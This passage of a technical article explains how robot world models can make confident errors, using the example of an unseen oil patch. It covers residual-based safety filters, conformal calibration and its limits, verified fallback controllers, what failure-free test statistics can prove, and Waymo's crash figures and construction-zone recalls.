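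Hu also distinguishes a miss from a collision. A miss does no harm if an obstacle leaves its predicted region two seconds into a plan that the robot replaced after a tenth of a second. A rare miss matters more near a stairwell, where one bad prediction among a thousand good ones can cause a fall.

### Searching the range for the worst case

Khan and Šiljak point to a way of using this range in a world model, which Cao and Bansal proposed in September 2026. It is a safety filter like the one in UNISafe, with a learned safety value $V$ that is low when the robot may no longer be able to avoid a failure. At each step the filter does the following:

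1. It encodes the new observation as a latent state $z_t$ and measures the error $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ of the state that the world model had predicted.
2. It updates the radius $q_t$ with the adaptive rule.
3. It predicts the state $\hat z_{t+1}$ that would follow the proposed action. The uncertainty set consists of all latent states within the radius of that prediction.
4. It searches the set for the state with the lowest safety value,

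$$\bar V = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le q_t} V(z)$$

5. If $\bar V$ is below a threshold, a fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the safety value is the workshop robot's clearance, with a threshold of 15 cm, and the model predicts a clearance of 60 cm. While recent errors are about 5 cm, subtracting them gives a worst case of 55 cm, and the robot continues. Once errors reach 50 cm, the worst case is 10 cm and the fallback policy brakes.

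The search is harder in a real latent space. The filter uses a gradient method, which may not find the worst state, and the result also depends on the accuracy of the value function $V$. If $V$ was trained on a dry floor, it may rate a state as recoverable when it isn't.

The filter also caps its radius, using a separate set of recordings. In the simulated arm tests described below, the target miss rate was 20%, and up to another 10% of steps could exceed the cap. The resulting bound, which holds with 95% probability, is 30% plus a term that shrinks with time. On the real arm, the corresponding figures were 45% and 75%. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the bound assumes new runs resemble the calibration recordings, and that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't formally guarantee safety.

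#### The slippery car

In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble score used by Seo and colleagues barely changed and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car collided. Maps of the score showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The latent prediction error, by contrast, rose sharply as soon as the car entered. This enlarged the uncertainty set and lowered the worst-case value, so the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

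This is close to the oil patch, but the test depends on a favourable layout, since the car had room to turn after its first steps in the zone.

### Consistent and wrong

A third filter in the slippery-car test also adapted while the car was moving, but failed. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the adaptive rule to the safety value instead of the predicted state. Their filter, ACoFi, rates an action before the robot takes it, with a value $Q$. Afterwards it computes an updated rating $R$ from the state the robot reached, and its score is

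$$\max\{Q - R,\; 0\}$$

The filter becomes more cautious when the robot ends up somewhere rated less safe than the action that took it there, but the same learned value function supplies both ratings. Suppose it rates a left turn at 0.60, the robot slides in the wrong direction to an unexpected place, and the function rates that place at 0.65. The score is zero because the rating didn't fall, so the filter doesn't adapt. In the slippery zone, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the value function rated the car as becoming safer while it sped towards the obstacle.

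In Huriot and colleagues' simulated driving task with movable obstacles, a filter with a fixed threshold spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states rated unsafe. At its most cautious setting, ACoFi spent 20, but it reached 0.8 goals per run instead of 1.16. Both the ratings and the method's guarantee are based on the learned safety value, not on actual collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and note that ACoFi doesn't certify the fallback policy as safe.

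### Tests on robot arms

Cao and Bansal then compared four filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The training data contained 1,714 safe recordings and 1,286 failures. Besides UNISafe and ACoFi, the comparison included LatentSafe, which makes no adjustment while the robot is moving.

With only the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. The researchers then changed the time between the model's steps or gave it observations up to four steps old. Under these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi, but it left more runs incomplete than before. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled, because it treats every unfamiliar state as a failure and the arm kept entering such states.

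An incomplete run is usually better than a toppled vase, and the researchers attribute many of the incomplete runs to the task policy, which had never learned to resume after an intervention. UNISafe was therefore safer on this measure. The case for the residual is that it finished more tasks while still failing rarely.

On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

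| Condition | Rescue of recordings that had failed |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | All four filters rescued many |
| A sudden, forceful throw | The new filter and UNISafe rescued many; LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few |
| Observations ten steps old | The new filter rescued many; the best of the others rescued half as many |

The third condition is the most relevant to planning hallucination. Old images look normal, so the ensemble agreed and its alarm did not go off while predictions and observations drifted apart. With the extra search, each step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but the arm had 67 milliseconds available.

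### Working out what a large residual means

A large residual means that the prediction and the sensor reading disagree, but either could be wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) presents a method that assumes the sensor is wrong and rejects readings that are improbable under the world model. This kept simulated driving agents working when sensors were noisy or faulty. On the oil, the same rule might discard the images that show the robot sliding. A second kind of sensor can help determine whether the prediction or the reading is wrong.

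Other methods assume that the model is wrong. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) makes the planner more cautious as the residual grows. The planner blends candidate action sequences, weighting each in proportion to $e^{-Z/\beta}$, where $Z$ is the predicted cost and $\beta$ is the temperature. If two candidates have costs of 1 and 2, the first gets 7.4 times the weight of the second at a temperature of 0.5, but only 1.6 times at a temperature of 2. A larger residual raises the temperature, so the planner relies less on a ranking that the model may have got wrong. A larger residual also widens the margins around obstacles.

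The method improved safety margins and success rates in simulations of a point mass and a two-jointed arm. Its proof assumes that the mismatch doesn't grow during the planned stretch. A robot on dry concrete with oil two metres ahead violates that assumption, because the mismatch is still small on the concrete but grows when the robot reaches the oil.

*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) instead uses observed errors to correct the next predictions. This suits errors that persist, such as those after a camera has moved.

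#### Correcting a fault in the actions

*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for one kind of cause, a consistent change in how commands take effect. A slipped joint may rotate every movement by ten degrees, or a worn motor may deliver only 70% of the commanded movement. The size of the residual can be a poor sign of such faults. A weak motor moves the robot less, and small movements are easier to predict, so the residual may even shrink.

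ACTUS uses the world model to work out which residuals a fault would produce. It calculates how the predicted next state would move if the command were turned or scaled slightly, and collects these directions in a matrix $J_t$. The residual is then roughly

$$r_t \approx J_t\,\delta + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\delta$ describes the fault and $\varepsilon_t$ is the model's ordinary error. The *shift score*,

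$$s_t = J_t^{\top}\,\Sigma_t^{-1}\, r_t$$

keeps the part of the residual that lies along those directions and gives less weight to directions in which the model is usually inaccurate ($\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of its normal errors). When the accumulated score is too large to be ordinary error, ACTUS raises an alarm, estimates $\delta$, and reverses its effect. If commands come out turned ten degrees to the left, it sends them turned ten degrees to the right.

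The researchers tested 254 such faults on three simulated tasks. For the weakest faults, the size of the residual had an AUC of only 0.44 to 0.60. The shift score beat the best competing detector by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every detector was nearly perfect. The table shows how often a planner then completed its task.

| Condition | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 87.3% | 52.0% |
| Fault, no correction | 65.0% | 37.8% |
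| Fault, best method that retrains the world model | 67.3% | 39.1% |
| Fault, ACTUS | 86.2% | 43.2% |
| Fault, planner told the true fault at the earliest alarm time | 86.4% | 44.0% |

ACTUS was quick in these tests partly because it pooled evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault. Correction began at the earliest possible point in 86 of 90 such groups on Push-T and in 43 of 60 on Cube. A single robot on Cube needed up to sixteen episodes to get 86% of the improvement it would have had from knowing the fault. Delay also lowered success on Cube, from 43.2% when correction began at the first block of actions to 41.0% when it began at the fourth. But correcting without waiting for an alarm lowered a healthy robot's success on Cube by 7.5 percentage points.

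Li and colleagues shifted the base joint of a real robot arm by ten degrees in a way that the joint sensors could not detect. ACTUS estimated the shift at 10.1 degrees using the wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the typical reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about as small as the arm's normal variation.

These tasks contained no hazards, and the method assumes that the fault rotates or scales the commands. Oil on the floor may not fit that assumption well. If it reduces the effect of steering to a tenth of normal, reversing the fault requires ten times the steering. That exceeds the robot's limits, and turning the wheels further doesn't restore their grip.

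### The distance covered before the robot can stop

Any monitor of this kind needs time to collect evidence, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. Suppose it travels at speed $v$, takes readings at intervals of $\Delta$, waits for $n$ of them to avoid a false alarm, and then brakes at a rate $b$. From the moment its motion first goes wrong, it needs

$$d = v\,n\,\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with three readings 0.1 seconds apart and braking at 4 metres per second squared, that is 0.6 metres of waiting and 0.5 metres of braking, or 1.1 metres in all. (This counts three full intervals, as when the trouble starts just after a reading.) If the stairs are a metre away when the wheels begin to slide, even a perfect alarm comes too late.

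The stopping distance is much longer on the oil, because braking at 4 metres per second squared requires grip. With the friction coefficient of 0.05 used earlier, braking alone takes 4.1 metres. The oil that the model failed to account for therefore also weakens the braking needed once the monitor detects the error.

Adaptive methods add their own delay. With Cao and Bansal's settings, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 from a target of 0.20, so the radius reaches its cap after about five misses. At the real arm's 15 steps per second, that takes a third of a second. The filter may react sooner, because large errors also widen the range directly as they enter the record.

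Some actions do irreversible harm in a single step, before the residual can be measured. The clean-up script on the file server deletes last week's backups with one command, and the residual is available only after they are gone. Similarly, the tomato can't be returned to the dustpan. For such actions, the residual is useful only if an earlier, harmless step would go wrong for the same reason.

A harmless step may also reveal nothing. On the oil, the residual can stay near zero until the robot turns or brakes.

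### Errors the encoder cannot see

The filters for latent world models compare two latent states, so they can't detect anything the encoder leaves out of both. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025) points out that a world model learns its latent state from reconstruction and prediction, with no guarantee that it represents the variables that matter for safety. If a battery overheats and no image shows it, the predicted and observed states may still match exactly.

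Partial losses have a milder effect. In Push-T, changed friction raised the latent residual by 30% and the error in the block's position by 45%. Engineers can also compute the residual on raw measurements, for example by comparing the wheels' rotation with the distance the robot has travelled. It helps to use several instruments. On the ACTUS arm, the camera revealed a fault that the joint sensors did not detect.

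Even with good sensors, a robot may not be able to measure its model's error. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) notes that standard adaptive methods need the true error in the dynamics after each prediction, which a robot usually can't observe directly. The paper instead uses a score that the robot can compute while running, which combines the model's error with outside disturbances.

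### Slowing down and probing

Lower speed shortens both the waiting distance and the braking distance. At 1 metre per second, the robot in the example needs 0.43 metres to stop instead of 1.1. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) calculates safe distances and speeds from similar quantities, and finds that the safe speed among moving obstacles can drop to zero if the brakes are too weak or the controller is too slow.

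*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) expresses distance as the number of measurements a robot can take before a collision. Its robot used a vision-language model that needed about 3 seconds per image. At 0.35 metres per second, the robot travelled about a metre in that time, so it could complete three measurements before reaching an obstacle 4 metres away.

A robot can also act in order to learn. The workshop robot could slow to 0.3 metres per second well before the bend and brake gently for 0.2 seconds, aiming to lose 1 metre per second every second. Its speed would fall to 0.1 metres per second on dry concrete, but only to about 0.2 on the oil. This difference would expose the mistake that all five models share, and the robot could still stop within about 10 centimetres, even on the oil.

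Several 2026 systems plan such tests:

- In *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), a robot has to put all movable objects on a mat. The planner's rules allow it to pick up an object only if it is known to be movable, so the planner inserts a push before it handles an untested one.
- *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026) has a legged robot measure the ground's resistance with each footstep. From this it estimates how much its legs will slip, and builds a map that also records how uncertain each estimate is.
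- *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) considers bottles that look identical but differ in friction and weight. The robot must learn how each one moves without tipping any of them over.

The main difficulty is that the test itself must be safe. A push that is gentle for a heavy bottle may topple a light one. A test also applies only to the place where it is done. A footstep measures only the ground under that foot, and a brake test on dry concrete cannot detect oil that starts a metre further on. The workshop robot would have to repeat its test as it approached the bend, moving slowly enough to have room to stop after the first bad result. It would also need a reason to test grip, and its dry-floor recordings provide none.

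## What can be guaranteed about a path predicted to be safe?

Any guarantee that a path is safe depends on at least one assumption that the world model's own data can't confirm. Engineers can guarantee an average error rate if new trips resemble earlier ones, or a safe stop if the floor's grip stays above a stated minimum. They can't guarantee that a detector will catch every confident error, because the evidence may be the same whether the path is safe or not.

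### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose that in two workshops, the robot's models learned from the same dry-floor recordings, and the robot now approaches the bend with the same camera image and wheel speeds. The floor ahead is dry in one workshop, but in the other it has a film of clear oil too thin for the camera to register.

A detector receives the recordings and the present observations, and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Its inputs are the same in both workshops, so it raises an alarm with the same probability $q$ in both. On the dry floor every alarm is false, and on the oil every silence is a miss. Therefore

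$$\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} = q + (1-q) = 1$$

A detector that never stops the robot on this dry floor always misses the oil. For any detector that uses only these inputs, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1, however large the network or the ensemble.

If the evidence differs only slightly between the two workshops, a detector can do only slightly better than guessing. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the workshops in the probability of any event the detector could respond to. The detector's false alarm rate and miss rate then add up to at least $1-d$. If a faint sheen makes $d$ equal to 0.1, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate misses the oil at least 85% of the time.

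*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports a test very close to this thought experiment. A planner pushed a simulated ball through a maze with a block at a random place in it. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. In every pair, a safety filter that used the world model's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes. It refused both pushes in 484 pairs, which blocked a safe push, and accepted both in the other 116, which allowed a collision.

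Here the camera images did show the block, but the world model's encoder had discarded that information. With a separate encoder trained only to predict safety, a filter was correct in 86% of the pairs. But no encoder can recover information that is missing from the observations, such as the presence of oil that the camera can't register.

For the oil, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, which could be a brake test, a grip sensor, or a maintenance record of a leaking machine. Even without that information, knowing how often oil appears can be enough to choose a route. Suppose the aisle is oily on one trip in 1,000, and a fall is as bad as 5,000 detours. The expected harm of driving down the aisle is then equal to five detours per trip, so the robot should always take the detour. It doesn't need to know which of the two workshops it is in if it has a plan that is safe in both.

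### A threshold from past errors

Ordinary conformal prediction gives a guarantee about averages. Unlike the adaptive version, it sets its threshold once, before the robot starts work. Engineers collect $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training, measure the model's error in each, and sort the errors by size. To keep the miss rate at or below $\alpha$, they set the threshold to the $k$-th smallest error, where

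$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

The rule assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it is within the threshold with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

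With 99 calibration trips and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 6 centimetres, the engineers can require every plan to have a predicted clearance of more than 6 centimetres. The calibration errors are measured against real outcomes, so the threshold includes the error that all the models share, which disagreement between the models does not measure.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 trips, the true rate for one particular set usually lies between about 91% and 98%. A higher threshold gives more assurance. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one, under the stronger assumption that the errors are independent and identically distributed. In the example, using the 98th smallest error as the threshold would keep the miss rate below 5% for more than 95% of calibration sets.

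The guarantee doesn't cover a trip over the oil if all 99 earlier trips were on a dry floor, because the new trip isn't exchangeable with them. It can also fail on a dry floor, because the planner affects which cases arise.

### How planning changes the cases

Suppose the calibration set contains 950 slow turns with errors below 5 centimetres and 50 fast turns with errors of 20 centimetres. A threshold set to cover 90% of these errors is below 5 centimetres. If the planner then chooses a fast turn 60% of the time, at least 60% of the errors exceed the threshold, even though neither the floor nor the model has changed.

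In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this effect with a released version of DINO-WM and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. The model's error was generally larger for larger movements. They drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, and repeated the test at three increasing levels of mismatch. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%, respectively.

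The remedy is to weight each calibration error by how much more often its case will arise in use. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the weight is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{use}}(s)}{d_{\text{cal}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{use}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{cal}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $d$ is how often the robot is in that state and $\pi$ is how often it then chooses that action. In the turning example, each fast turn gets a weight of $0.60/0.05 = 12$ and each slow turn about 0.42, which raises the threshold to 20 centimetres. Under the strongest shift in the experiment, exact weights restored coverage to 91.0%. Weights estimated by a classifier, which learned to tell calibration inputs from inputs in use, gave 90.9%. The classifier didn't need to know any outcomes from the new conditions.

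A few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. Under the strongest shift, 500 calibration cases carried as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping each weight at five raised the equivalent number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

The method also requires that the same action in the same state still has the same distribution of outcomes, which isn't true on the oil. Every action the planner may choose must also be one that could have appeared in the calibration data. The experiment reweighted recorded movements and did not use a planner. A real planner searches for plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, so weights based only on the size of a movement could miss much of the shift.

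Raising the threshold can change the cases again, because the planner then chooses different paths. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that updating safety margins can invalidate the guarantee for this reason. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance for how far the errors can shift from one policy to the next. This allowance requires a known limit on that shift.

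*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how much more likely any action can be under a new policy than under an existing safe one. It sets this limit using data from the safe policy, so the guarantee applies to the policy that engineers select. The method needs a starting policy with acceptable risk, and the situations the robot meets have to stay the same. According to the paper, engineers may have to recalibrate if those situations change, for example when a machine leaks oil.

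### What an average can hide

Even with perfectly exchangeable cases, an average guarantee can conceal complete failure in a small region. Suppose 2% of all trips, in calibration and in use, cross oil, and the model's range misses the outcome on every one of them. If it also misses on 3% of the other trips, the overall miss rate is

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.049$$

This meets a 5% target although the robot has no protection on oil. Even a 2% target would allow the same failure if the model made no other errors.

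Engineers could calibrate the oily trips separately if they could identify them. A set of 1,000 trips would include about 20 oily ones, just enough to set a 95% threshold, which would be the largest of the 20 errors. But the robot would also need to know before each trip which threshold to use, and the two-worlds argument applies to that decision too.

In the maze experiment, for example, Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter to accept at most 2% of hazardous pushes. The version that used the world model's latent state accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those where the block caused the hazard. The overall rate hid this failure because most hazards were collisions with the walls, which the filter could predict from the ball's position and speed.

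### The price in refused actions

A filter can always reduce misses by refusing more, and conformal calibration puts no limit on how many safe actions it refuses. To measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous examples, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse the safe ones to stop the hazards. The *overlap* is the share of all safe examples that lie in these mixed cells, so it is the smallest share such a filter can refuse while accepting none of the recorded hazards.

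The comparison covered three designs. One used the world model's ordinary latent state, another also trained the world model to predict safety labels, and the third used the separate safety encoder. All three filters in the table have the same 2% target. The last two columns come from runs with a planner.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
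|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 48% |

With the separate encoder, the filter prevented most collisions, and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The other two filters had slightly fewer collisions, but they often avoided them by stopping the ball permanently. Tightening the target from 20% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 4% to 67% for the ordinary latent state and from 4% to 28% for the separate encoder.

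The overlap depends on the size of the cells, so it is only comparable between designs that use the same cell size. The share of refused actions also depends on how well each classifier learned. A filter that received the simulator's exact state had better information than the one with the separate encoder, but it refused 26% of safe actions, which was a larger share.

The formal guarantee also doesn't cover the planner runs, because the calibration hazards came from random pushes. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work. Even where the guarantee holds, the 2% applies to each hazardous proposal. If a planner makes twelve such proposals on one trip, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 24%.

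### Safeguards outside the world model

Engineers can design an independent safeguard to work on both the dry floor and the oil, so it doesn't have to check whether the world model is right. The workshop robot could have a downward-facing distance sensor that detects the edge of the stairs half a metre ahead and triggers the brakes. This works only if the sensor detects the edge reliably and the robot can stop within half a metre.

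A speed limit can make the second assumption hold if engineers set it so that the robot's stopping distance fits within the sensor's range even at the lowest grip it could meet. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the dry floor's friction coefficient of 0.6, the robot can travel at up to 1.9 metres per second. Allowing for a coefficient as low as 0.05 reduces the limit to 0.65 metres per second. At that speed the robot stops before the stairs even if every model in its ensemble is wrong about the floor. The guarantee holds only if the grip never falls below the assumed minimum, and the limit also slows the robot on dry concrete.

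This reasoning extends to more complicated manoeuvres with a *verified fallback controller*. A state is recoverable if the fallback, started from there, avoids every failure and brings the robot to a condition it can hold safely, such as standing still. The filter accepts an action only if the next state is also recoverable, and otherwise runs the fallback. Mootz and colleagues give a short proof that the fallback keeps the robot in recoverable states, because each step continues a course that was already safe.

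The proof assumes that engineers know the true dynamics and that the filter can identify recoverable states. If they verified the fallback only for a dry floor, the robot might start braking 20 centimetres before the stairs and, on a slipperier floor, slide over the edge. They would have to verify the fallback for the lowest grip the robot could meet.

*Reachable-set analysis* calculates every position the robot could reach, given stated limits on what is uncertain. It can work from physics alone. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and uses all the available grip to turn left. After half a second, the turn has moved it 53 centimetres sideways on the dry floor but only 6 centimetres on the oil. If the analysis allows for the whole range of friction, the reachable positions include those where the robot slides towards the stairs. The robot then has to reject the plan or slow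 down, even if it has no information about the oil.

Engineers can also build the set around a world model's predictions if they can state a limit on its error. Suppose each step adds at most 1 centimetre of new error and increases the existing error by at most 10%. After ten steps, the robot is within 16 centimetres of its predicted position, so a plan with 20 centimetres of clearance would pass. But if the new error on oil is actually 10 centimetres per step, the set needs a radius of 1.6 metres. A limit measured on dry-floor recordings therefore doesn't guarantee safety on oil, even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

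In a latent space, the stated error limit isn't enough to guarantee safety, because different physical states can share the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues describe a second margin for how much less safe the robot could be in another physical state that shares its latent state. For the oily and dry floors, this margin has to cover the difference between a clean turn and a fall.

As with Knight and Leveson's programs, engineers can't assume that safeguards fail independently. A planner and an emergency brake that both rely on dry-floor braking distances may fail on the same trip.

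### What failure-free tests prove

Tests on the complete robot don't require a theory of its errors. If it fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trips without a fall, engineers can say that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need three million trips. Mootz and colleagues checked their braking fallback in 2,500 simulated runs and saw no later contact, which would put its failure rate below 0.12% if the runs were independent.

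The trials also have to resemble actual use. Three thousand safe trips on a dry floor support a failure rate below 0.1% on dry floors, but they are not evidence about oil. Sampling real trips at random makes the trials representative, but the result only limits the average failure rate across all trips. If one trip in 1,000 crosses oil and the robot always falls there, it still has a 74% chance of completing 300 trips safely. The conclusion that its overall failure rate is below 1% would be correct, but it would not apply to the trips that cross oil.

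### Waymo's mileage and the construction zones

The robotaxi company Waymo has one of the largest records of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

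The evidence is thinner for a single city. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no such crashes in 8.624 million miles. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Drivers who crashed at the human rate would have about a 15% chance of having no such crashes over the same distance. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to show by this rule that its rate there is below the human rate.

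Here too, an average can hide differences between subgroups. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own later figures show a far lower rate of injury crashes in Austin than for human drivers, so the result also depends on the period and the kind of crash.

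Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has few freeway miles. The comparison combines many software versions, so good results from an old version count towards the average for the current one. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, and that it uses a different process to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

These statistics don't cover the times the cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists six cases in April when cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. By 29 June, every Waymo car that could drive without a human had new software meant to correct the problem.

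On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another active closure, on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the incident caused no collisions or injuries. California then barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026) reports that they affected 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

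An entry that harms nobody doesn't appear in an injury rate, even if it exposes a serious weakness. The entries also came in groups, which suggests that cars with the same software respond similarly to the same closure. If a thousand cars drive past one closure, their trips are much closer to a single trial than to a thousand independent ones. A fleet's mileage can therefore grow much faster than its evidence about rare situations.

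The recall report doesn't establish that any of these events was a planning hallucination. It attributes them to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Wrong priorities would be a fault in how the planner scores paths, which can occur even when every prediction is right. The report doesn't disclose what the software predicted on those roads or how uncertain those predictions were.
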